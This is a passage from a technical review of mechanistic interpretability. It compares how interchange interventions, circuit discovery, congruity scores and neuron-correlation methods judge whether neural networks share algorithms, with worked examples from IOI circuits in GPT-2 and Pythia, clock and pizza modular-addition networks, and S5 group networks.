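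Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter for comparing networks, because finding one algorithm in several places still supports the claim that the network uses it. But if two different algorithms pass the test on the same network, a researcher who tests one on the first network and the other on the second could report a difference between two identical networks. Two networks that pass the same test may also differ in ways the test doesn't cover.

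XOR has only four possible inputs, so it allows few distinct interventions. Interventions on a richer task might rule out more candidates, but there would also be more to begin with, too many to list. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. That is reasonable for steering one network, but a claim that two networks share an algorithm needs evidence against the alternatives.

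### Activations outside the normal range

Interchange interventions, like stitching, can produce activations that a network never has on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* includes a proof that this is hard to avoid when swapping individual units. Suppose a two-unit layer's activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first unit's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same happens for almost any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. A's swaps on the four inputs used earlier stay within its normal activations because those inputs are the corners of such a box.

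The paper also reports divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. Their results can still be valid, because some divergence is harmless. If the next layer's weights are W and the swap adds an unwanted vector v to the activation h, with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the divergence doesn't affect claims about that layer's output. Setting B's second unit to 1,000 is an example. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers respond only to the sign of an activation.

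Divergence is a problem when it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as when the second unit in Makelov and colleagues' example goes from 0 to 2. It can also change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

The proposed remedy is the counterfactual latent loss, which penalizes a map when swapped activations are far from natural ones with the desired values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced divergence without lowering IIA. A version that applies only to the directions thought to matter also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. But the loss would not expose B, because B's activations after the swap are normal.

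Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations can identify misleading successes. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could switch them on. They could tell which successful interventions had relied on the pathways by turning the pathways off.

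On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures detected misleading interventions worse than chance (AUC 0.21 to 0.46), because these interventions were often closer to normal activations than the others were. DAS also tended to find the hidden pathways. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on the pathways.

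A better test uses later layers. Liu and Chen limited each later unit to its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed units outside that range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

Because Liu and Chen planted these pathways, their figures don't show how common the problem is in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a subject–verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

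### Controls for comparing two networks

A comparison of two networks should use the same type of map for both, preferably linear, since a more flexible map could hide a difference between them. If a nonlinear map seems necessary, researchers should report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at several levels of map complexity. They should also fit the same maps to untrained copies of both networks, using the same number of training examples. Only the improvement in IIA over those copies is evidence about what training produced.

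Test inputs should contain new names, objects or templates, not just new pairings of training inputs. Some pairs should also differ in both addends, because if the base and source differ only in x₁, replacing x₁ has the same effect as replacing the whole sum, and even C passes. Pairs that differ in a single variable are still useful for checking whether intervening on a direction has an effect when swapping the whole component has none, which was the warning sign in GPT-2's feed-forward layer.

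Researchers should also test each network against the same set of competing causal models. If several models pass, the result supports only what those models have in common. For A and B, the shared claim is that the sum determines the output. B can pass every control described here, including a test on new inputs with a linear map, even though its output layer ignores the second unit. A researcher has to examine the connections between units to discover this.

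## Finding circuits and matching them between models

A researcher can find which of B's hidden units affect its output by overwriting each unit in turn, without reading the weights. In the earlier swaps from (4, 0) into (1, 2), overwriting the first unit changed the output from 3 to 4 in B and from 3 to 6 in A. Overwriting the second unit changes A's output from 3 to 1 but leaves B's at 3. B's circuit for addition therefore contains one hidden unit and A's contains two. The interchange interventions for x₁ did not reveal this difference, which matters only if single units are meaningful parts of the network.

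In language models, the parts of a circuit are usually much larger. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that "circuit" first meant a set of connected features, and that researchers now also use the word for connected components such as attention heads.

### Patching, scoring and checking

Most searches for a circuit follow the same steps:

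1. Choose a task and a metric. A common metric is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one.
2. Pair each clean prompt x with a corrupted prompt x′ that calls for a different answer.
3. Patch each component or connection, which means performing an interchange intervention with x as the base and x′ as the source. The part's score is the resulting change in the metric.
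4. Average the scores over many prompts and keep the parts with the largest absolute averages.
5. Run the model on x again with everything outside the circuit held at its values on x′, and check whether the behaviour survives.

The last step measures faithfulness,

Φ = (M_circuit(x) − M(x′)) / (M(x) − M(x′)),

where M is the metric for the whole model and M_circuit is the metric when only the circuit responds to x. A perfect circuit scores 1. B's first unit does so on the example above, because (3 − 4) / (3 − 4) = 1. A's first unit alone gives (1 − 4) / (3 − 4) = 3, so it overshoots.

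Patching one head also changes every later component that reads its output. Path patching separates these effects. The researcher records the activations on both prompts, then patches one head (the sender) while holding all later heads at their original values, except for a chosen receiver. A final run with the receiver's new activation measures how much the path from sender to receiver affects the output. Researchers usually start with the heads that affect the output directly and work backwards.

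Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection and prompt, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies each activation's change by the gradient of the metric. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

Researchers choose how many parts of the model to keep in a circuit. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched circuits with up to 5% of the model's connections for the smallest one that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They note that there is no definitive way to establish that a circuit contains every relevant part. The exhaustive search on XOR networks also showed that a model can have more than one faithful circuit.

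### John, Mary and the attention heads

One of the best-studied circuits completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification (IOI), and Makelov and colleagues used a version of it to test subspaces in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues found the circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022. It works roughly as follows:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. (An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it.)
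2. Inhibition heads use this information to write a signal into the residual stream that steers later heads away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the names. Because of the signal, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit also has negative mover heads, which lower the probability of any name they attend to.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium with 1,000 sentences and found every type of head from GPT-2 small, but the negative movers behaved differently. In GPT-2 small these heads attend to all the names, which perhaps hedges the prediction and avoids large losses. GPT-2 medium has one active negative mover, in layer 19, which attends only to the second "John" and lowers its probability. This head contributed more to the right answer than any other.

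### Three criteria for a match

Whether the two GPT-2 circuits match depends on the criterion:

- Overlap of components: the circuits contain the same heads or connections. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|, where E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of parts.
- Correspondence of roles: each type of head in one circuit has a counterpart that does the same job in the other.
- Agreement on the algorithm: both circuits go through the same steps, however many heads carry out each step.

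Measuring the overlap between circuits in two models requires knowing which heads in one correspond to which heads in the other. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so nothing in it corresponds by position to layer 19 of GPT-2 medium. Two models of identical design have the same problem if they start from different seeds, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Overlap is meaningful between circuits in a single network, or between a network and a later checkpoint of it.

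Merullo and colleagues used it this way to compare GPT-2 medium's circuits for two tasks, IOI and reporting the colour of one of several objects in a list. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The IOI circuit also had three inhibition heads and the negative mover, while the colour circuit had three heads that gather information about the question.

Heads' roles can be compared across architectures, but showing that two roles match takes causal evidence, since two heads may attend to the same words and affect the output differently. Merullo and colleagues provided such evidence in the colour task, where GPT-2 medium was right only 49.6% of the time. When they forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the mover heads attended less to those colours, as the IOI circuit predicts.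 If the same intervention had the predicted effect in two models, that would be much better evidence of matching roles than similar attention patterns.

GPT-2 small and medium use the same algorithm if we describe it as only the three steps above, but not if we also include what the negative movers do.

### Pythia during training and across sizes

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia, a family of language models with 154 saved checkpoints per model. They studied models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

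The relevant heads appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the models learned the name task. This may explain why, beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks faster.

Heads did not always keep their roles during training. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence such as a list of numbers, support the year task. This behaviour later weakened without a drop in performance on the task. More generally, Tigges and colleagues found that different heads could take over a role while the algorithm for IOI stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although larger models tended to have larger circuits. A comparison based only on overlap would have counted these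 replacements of heads as changes of mechanism.

The circuits in Pythia and GPT-2 small differ in how their copy suppression heads affect performance. These heads lower the probability of a name that earlier layers already favour. They hurt performance in GPT-2 small by suppressing the right name, but they help in Pythia because both names are already strong candidates and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia in this respect.

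### How much the search itself varies

Before attributing a difference between two circuits to the models, we need to know how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated on one model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the tasks with names, verbs and years. The table shows averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

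| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling of the same prompts, with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task. Resampling alone still produced quite different circuits. These differences come partly from the models themselves, because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact patching scores was often about half their mean, while for EAP's approximate scores it often exceeded the mean.

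The settings can matter even more. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they used to replace activations. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, yet the two shared only three connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for some of this, because the index would have been only 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. On the name task, the index between some versions was as low as 0.071, but all of those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is not evidence of several mechanisms.

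Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation from resampling by changing the score. If aₖ is an activation after k of K equal steps from the corrupted input to the clean one, and gₖ is the gradient of the metric at that point, the two scores are

EAP-IG: Σₖ gₖ(a_K − a₀) / K,

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ(aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, as if the activation changed by the same amount at each step. The new method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the actual change at that step. Circuits found with CEAP on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

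A better score did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost never between groups. Méloux and colleagues report high overlap for paraphrases, which is compatible with this result if averaging over many prompts gives a similar mixture of circuits each time. But a researcher who uses different sets of templates on two models could find different circuits even if the models were identical.

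Faithfulness is also hard to compare between single prompts. For one prompt, Φ's distance from 1 grew from about 0.27 with 31 connections to about 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues attribute such extreme values mainly to a denominator close to zero, which occurs when the model itself responds almost identically to the clean and corrupted prompts.

A fair comparison therefore uses the same templates and settings for both models and repeats the search on resampled prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Overlap has no clear meaning between models, so the equivalent check is whether each role appears in most of the repeats.

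The results on Pythia are somewhat uncertain for the same reason. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG with only 70 sentences for IOI, so noise may explain some of the turnover in circuit components between checkpoints. Noise is less likely to explain the weakening of particular heads, because the team also measured each head's behaviour directly.

### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

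The method of Sun and Toneva, which compares networks with altered variants of themselves, avoids having to label heads. It starts from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so the variants serve as a sample:

1. Create two variants of each network by altering components that are unimportant for the task.
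2. Take a variant of network 1 and check whether it is at least as close to the other variant of network 1 as to a variant of network 2. Count 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. Make the corresponding check for network 2.
3. Repeat both steps n times and add up the counts to get s. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variants of both networks are thoroughly mixed, each check succeeds about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If every variant is closer to its own network, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. A congruity of 0.43 can arise when about 79% of the checks succeed.

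The distance between two networks depends on how well a linear map can turn each one's activations into the other's:

d = max(min_P ‖PH₁ − H₂‖, min_R ‖H₁ − RH₂‖).

H₁ and H₂ hold the activations from all the layers, and P and R are linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. Taking the larger of the two errors penalizes pairs in which one network has lost information that the other retains.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect this distance to the distance between algorithms. Apart from error terms, a large d implies that the algorithms differ. Only if the networks that implement each algorithm do not vary too widely does a small d imply that the algorithms are similar. The error terms include how far each layer is from being a linear function of the output, which could be large in the early layers of a language model.

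The six hand-written algorithms for detecting permutations provide a test with known answers. Four of them sort the list, then check it in different ways. For example, one compares the gaps between neighbouring numbers, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The 100 networks for each algorithm had between 2 and 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

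Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on 200 IOI sentences, with 10 variants of each model. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva take this to confirm that the Pythia models share one algorithm and the GPT-2 models share another, and suggest that an analysis of Pythia-160M would also apply to Pythia-2.8B.

The agreement within families is encouraging, but the low score between them is harder to interpret. Models in one family share more than their method for IOI, and any of those similarities could make their activations more alike. The heads' roles also do not divide neatly by family, because GPT-2 medium and Pythia both have heads that suppress the repeated name. Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next token in ordinary text and identifying parts of speech, and found a congruity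 of 0.48. That is well above the 0.13 for two families doing the same task, which suggests that the score partly measures whether the activations come from the same model.

The score also depends on which components the researcher alters. If too few are altered, the variants of each network hardly differ, so nearly every check succeeds and congruity is close to 0 even for two networks with the same algorithm. If some of the altered components belong to the algorithm, the variants can differ so much that different algorithms look alike. Sun and Toneva point out that their method needs only a set of individually unimportant components, which is easier to find than a minimal circuit. But a head that is unimportant for one sentence template may matter for another, so the altered components must be unimportant for every prompt in the comparison.

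Allowing only linear maps can make two networks look different even when they use the same algorithm. For example, if one network stores an intermediate result along a straight direction and the other stores it on a curve, there may be no linear map that aligns them. Sun and Toneva note that one could first apply a nonlinear transformation to the activations. But more flexible transformations also make it easier to align unrelated networks, as Sutter and colleagues found with untrained language models.

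## Modular addition and group tasks: do separately trained networks use one algorithm?

Researchers can describe small networks trained on modular addition much more completely than GPT-2, so they can check comparisons between these small networks more thoroughly. Nobody can write out in full how GPT-2 picks a name, so a comparison between GPT-2 and Pythia has no known mechanism to be checked against. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, for example, p = 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can run them all and describe most of the network's behaviour with formulas. Unlike the hand-written networks that sort or count, these networks learned their methods through training.

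### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. It first memorized those pairs and began to answer the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. They then worked out its method, now usually called the clock:

1. For some whole number k, the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The embedding turns each number a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle.
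2. The attention and feed-forward layers add the two angles, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the logit cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc, which equals cos w(a + b − c) and is highest when c is the right answer.

For 10 + 3 with p = 12 and k = 1, each step around the circle is 30°. The number 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point for 1, at 30°. The logit is 1 for c = 1, about 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7.

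With p = 113, a single frequency would leave a gap of only 0.0015 between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their logits. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

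A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with that sum reduced the loss. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

### The pizza

The clock algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies activations by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held the attention weights constant, so the transformer just added the two embeddings before its feed-forward layer. It still learned addition modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently.

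This network uses the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into pizza slices. On the 12-hour face, 10 and 3 add up to 1 (modulo 12), and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), on the line at 15°. The numbers 4 and 9 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is (−0.25, −0.07), on the same line on the other side of the centre.

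The network has to identify the line from either side, which requires absolute values rather than multiplication. Two ReLU units can compute each one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One way to finish the calculation is to double the angle, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. For 10 + 3, this gives roughly (0.18, 0.09), a point at about 27°. The nearest number is 1, at 30°.

The pizza's logit is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's logit multiplied by the length of the midpoint. That length is close to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, so every answer gets the same logit. Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention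 network, its accuracy was 32.8%, but with six circles it was 100%.

They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradient with respect to the first embedding and its gradient with respect to the second. It is 1 for the pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and generally lower for the clock. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and an ordinary transformer scored 0.33.
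- Distance irrelevance is based on the logits of the right answers. It is their standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference largely determines the logit, as in the pizza. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues then blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. One-layer networks with little ordinary attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with more tended to learn the clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock, perhaps because widening strengthens the feed-forward layer more than the attention. Some networks in between may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. The architecture affected which algorithm the networks learned, but all of them were 100% accurate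 on held-out pairs.

Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these mostly unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular embeddings as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so their frequency may depend on the training set-up and on how strictly one defines a circle.

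### Shuffling cards: matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the clock to any finite group. Their algorithm uses a group representation in the mathematical sense, which is unrelated to the representation in a network's layer. A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the logit tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)). This logit is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and different frequencies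 w give different representations. The logit is 2 cos w(a + b − c), which is twice the clock's.

Chughtai and colleagues reported finding this algorithm in every network they trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each. But the 50 networks they trained on S₅ from different seeds did not all use the same matrices. Most used the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Others used five-dimensional representations or more than two representations. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share a family of circuits, but against strong universality, meaning that they learn the same circuits.

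Their main S₅ network also shows how a similarity index can mislead. In the units that handled the standard representation, the product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance, and the separate inputs ρ(a) and ρ(b) for about 77%. Yet removing the product raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing, while removing everything else had no effect. An index that weights directions by variance, as CKA does, would mostly compare activity that does not affect the output.

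In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S₅ and S₆ but explained it differently. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of the sign. The units seemed to test whether the combined shuffle belongs to particular cosets. A coset is the set you get by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the 24 shuffles in S₅ that move the card in position 5 to position 1 form a coset.

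One unit tests for this coset by adding two numbers. The first depends on where the first shuffle moves the card from position 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for positions 1 to 5. The second depends on which position's card the second shuffle moves to position 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1 to 5. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second moves it from there to position 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in position 4 to position 1, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. ReLU turns this into 0, but a partner unit with the signs reversed returns 4. A positive value from either unit rules out every answer in the coset. Five starting positions and five destinations give 25 such tests, which are enough to identify any shuffle.

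The logits can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. For the standard representation, the trace of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards that the shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The matrix algorithm's logit for c is therefore the number of cards that ab and c send to the same position, minus 1, and the coset tests effectively count the same thing. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, but that doesn't settle the question either. A permutation matrix records where each card goes, so a network that had only tested coset membership would contain much the same information.

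Evidence that could decide has to come from cases where the explanations differ, and Stander and colleagues offer several:

- The coset account implies that a unit's input from each shuffle is constant within a coset. In 228 networks, the vast majority of units came very close to this for some subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict.
- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lets one unit do the work of two in the coset account. The replacement kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss.
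- Some units that test cosets of the same kind of subgroup correspond to one set of matrices in some runs and another set in others. The matrix account treats these as different circuits, although they behave identically.

These results favour cosets as a description of what single units do. They are weaker evidence against the matrix account as a coarser description, because that account doesn't specify how ReLU units would carry out the multiplication.

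Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combine parts of both explanations. They found that the matrices rearrange a finite set of vectors stored in the weights. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and shuffling the cards shuffles the vectors in the same way. The shuffles that move one given vector to another form a coset, which explains why both earlier teams found evidence for their explanations.

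They also applied a stricter test, which Gross and colleagues had used in 2024 on networks that find the largest of four numbers. A correct explanation should let a program prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying every input. Using their explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks and ran three times as fast as the exhaustive check. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. However, a proof may fail because of the proof method rather than the explanation, and their own explanation didn't guarantee 95% for the other networks.

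### One algorithm for clock, pizza and cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, the numbers below 12 that leave remainder 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that leave remainder 3 after division by 4 are 3, 7 and 11. Each list is a coset, and 7 is the only number in both.

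This works only when p has suitable factors, which the primes 59 and 113 lack. But a cosine wave can approximate a remainder even when p is prime. With p = 66, the output of a unit that computes cos(2π × 11a/66) depends only on a's remainder after division by 6, so it is the same for 0, 6 and 12. With p = 67, which is prime, the outputs for 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that give nearly equal outputs in this way an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and several frequencies together single out one number.

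McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, including transformers with the attention settings that produce clocks and pizzas. In the first layer, nearly every unit was close to a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b. Replacing units with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although the deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as their theorem about randomly chosen frequencies suggests. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding were the exception: they learned about p/2 frequencies, and the researchers don't know why.

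The shared algorithm is partly a matter of definition, because any unit that follows a single wave responds to an approximate coset. The more informative findings are that the units follow waves at all and that a few frequencies are enough. The shared algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is where the clock and the pizza differ, so the two belong to one family but still have the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. McCracken and colleagues use Stander and colleagues' cosets to link their result to S₅ and conjecture that it holds for all groups, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

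*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also looks for a common description. Two points, each on its own circle, together define one point on a torus, the surface of a ring. Addition maps this torus to a circle, and the paper hypothesizes that different architectures split this same map into different intermediate steps. Periodic features also appear when the numbers are given as images. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network adds such numbers using trigonometric identities.

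*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication use the same clock algorithm as networks trained on modular addition. They had seemed to need a different one because they appear to use nearly every frequency when the numbers are in their usual order. For a prime p, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number modulo p, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. With p = 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. An apparent difference between two mechanisms can therefore come from the method of analysis.

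### The answer at each level of detail

| Level of description | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Narrow down the answer with waves of several frequencies | Yes, in the modular-addition networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Combine the inputs by multiplication or by averaging | Depends on the architecture |
| Use particular frequencies or group representations | Often not, even if only the seed differs |
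| Assign each job to a particular unit | No, because the order of units is arbitrary |

Frequencies can vary between networks because none suits the task better than another. If p is prime, multiplying every number by 3 leaves all the sums correct but turns a clock with frequency 1 into a clock with frequency 3. For p = 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them. If each network used five frequencies picked at random, 61% of pairs of networks would have no frequency in common.

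Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so linear CKA between the embeddings of two such clocks would be 0 in the ideal case. A clock and a pizza with the same five frequencies, equally weighted, would have a CKA of 1. CKA at this layer therefore depends on the frequencies, not the algorithm. Stitching the embeddings of one clock into the other would also fail, because no affine map turns the angle for 14a into the angle for 35a. A researcher who understands one of the clocks could still explain the other quickly, since a Fourier transform of its embeddings would show the new frequencies.

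## How many neurons, attention heads and circuits recur across random seeds in language models

No known formula describes a whole language model the way one describes the clock algorithm, so researchers retrain the model from several seeds and count how many of its parts reappear. About 1% of neurons reappear, while induction heads appear in every run. These results differ partly because each study has its own rule for deciding that two parts match.

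### Sets of retrained models

Retraining a language model is expensive, so many of these studies use a few public sets of models. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released one such set and describe two older ones:

| Set | Models | Training runs | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2022) | BERT-base | 25 | 28, for five of the runs |
| Mistral (2021) | GPT-2 small and medium | 5 of each | 600 per run |
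| PolyPythias (2025) | Pythia with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 of each | 154 per run |

Models in a set usually have similar accuracy but often choose different answers, so some of what happens inside them must differ. Van der Wal and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. They compared each Pythia model with the original model of the same size. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then settled near 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means two models agree 62.5% of the time.

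The same team trained classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The classifiers did about equally well across seeds, and their accuracy rose at similar points in the models' training. So the models seem to learn similar information on a similar schedule, but we can't tell from this whether they store it in matching neurons or heads.

### Matching neurons by correlation

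Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in the Mistral models. They counted only the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. For five models of the same size, a to e, the procedure is:

1. Run all five models on the same 100 million tokens of text and record every neuron's activation at every token.
2. Take neuron i in model a and compute its Pearson correlation with every neuron in model b, whatever the layer.
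3. Keep the highest of these correlations.
4. Multiply the activations of each layer in b by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Find neuron i's highest correlation with the resulting mixtures.
5. Subtract the baseline in step 4 from the correlation in step 3.
6. Do the same for models c, d and e, and average the four differences.

The result is the neuron's excess correlation,

ϱᵢ = (1/4) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ),

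where m runs over the other four models, ρᵢⱼ is neuron i's correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is its correlation with mixture j. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principle dictates this threshold.

The baseline is needed because the best of tens of thousands of correlations can be fairly high even if no neuron really corresponds. The mixtures provide just as many candidates and carry much the same information, but each combines multiple neurons. A neuron therefore has a high excess correlation only if individual neurons in the other models respond similarly.

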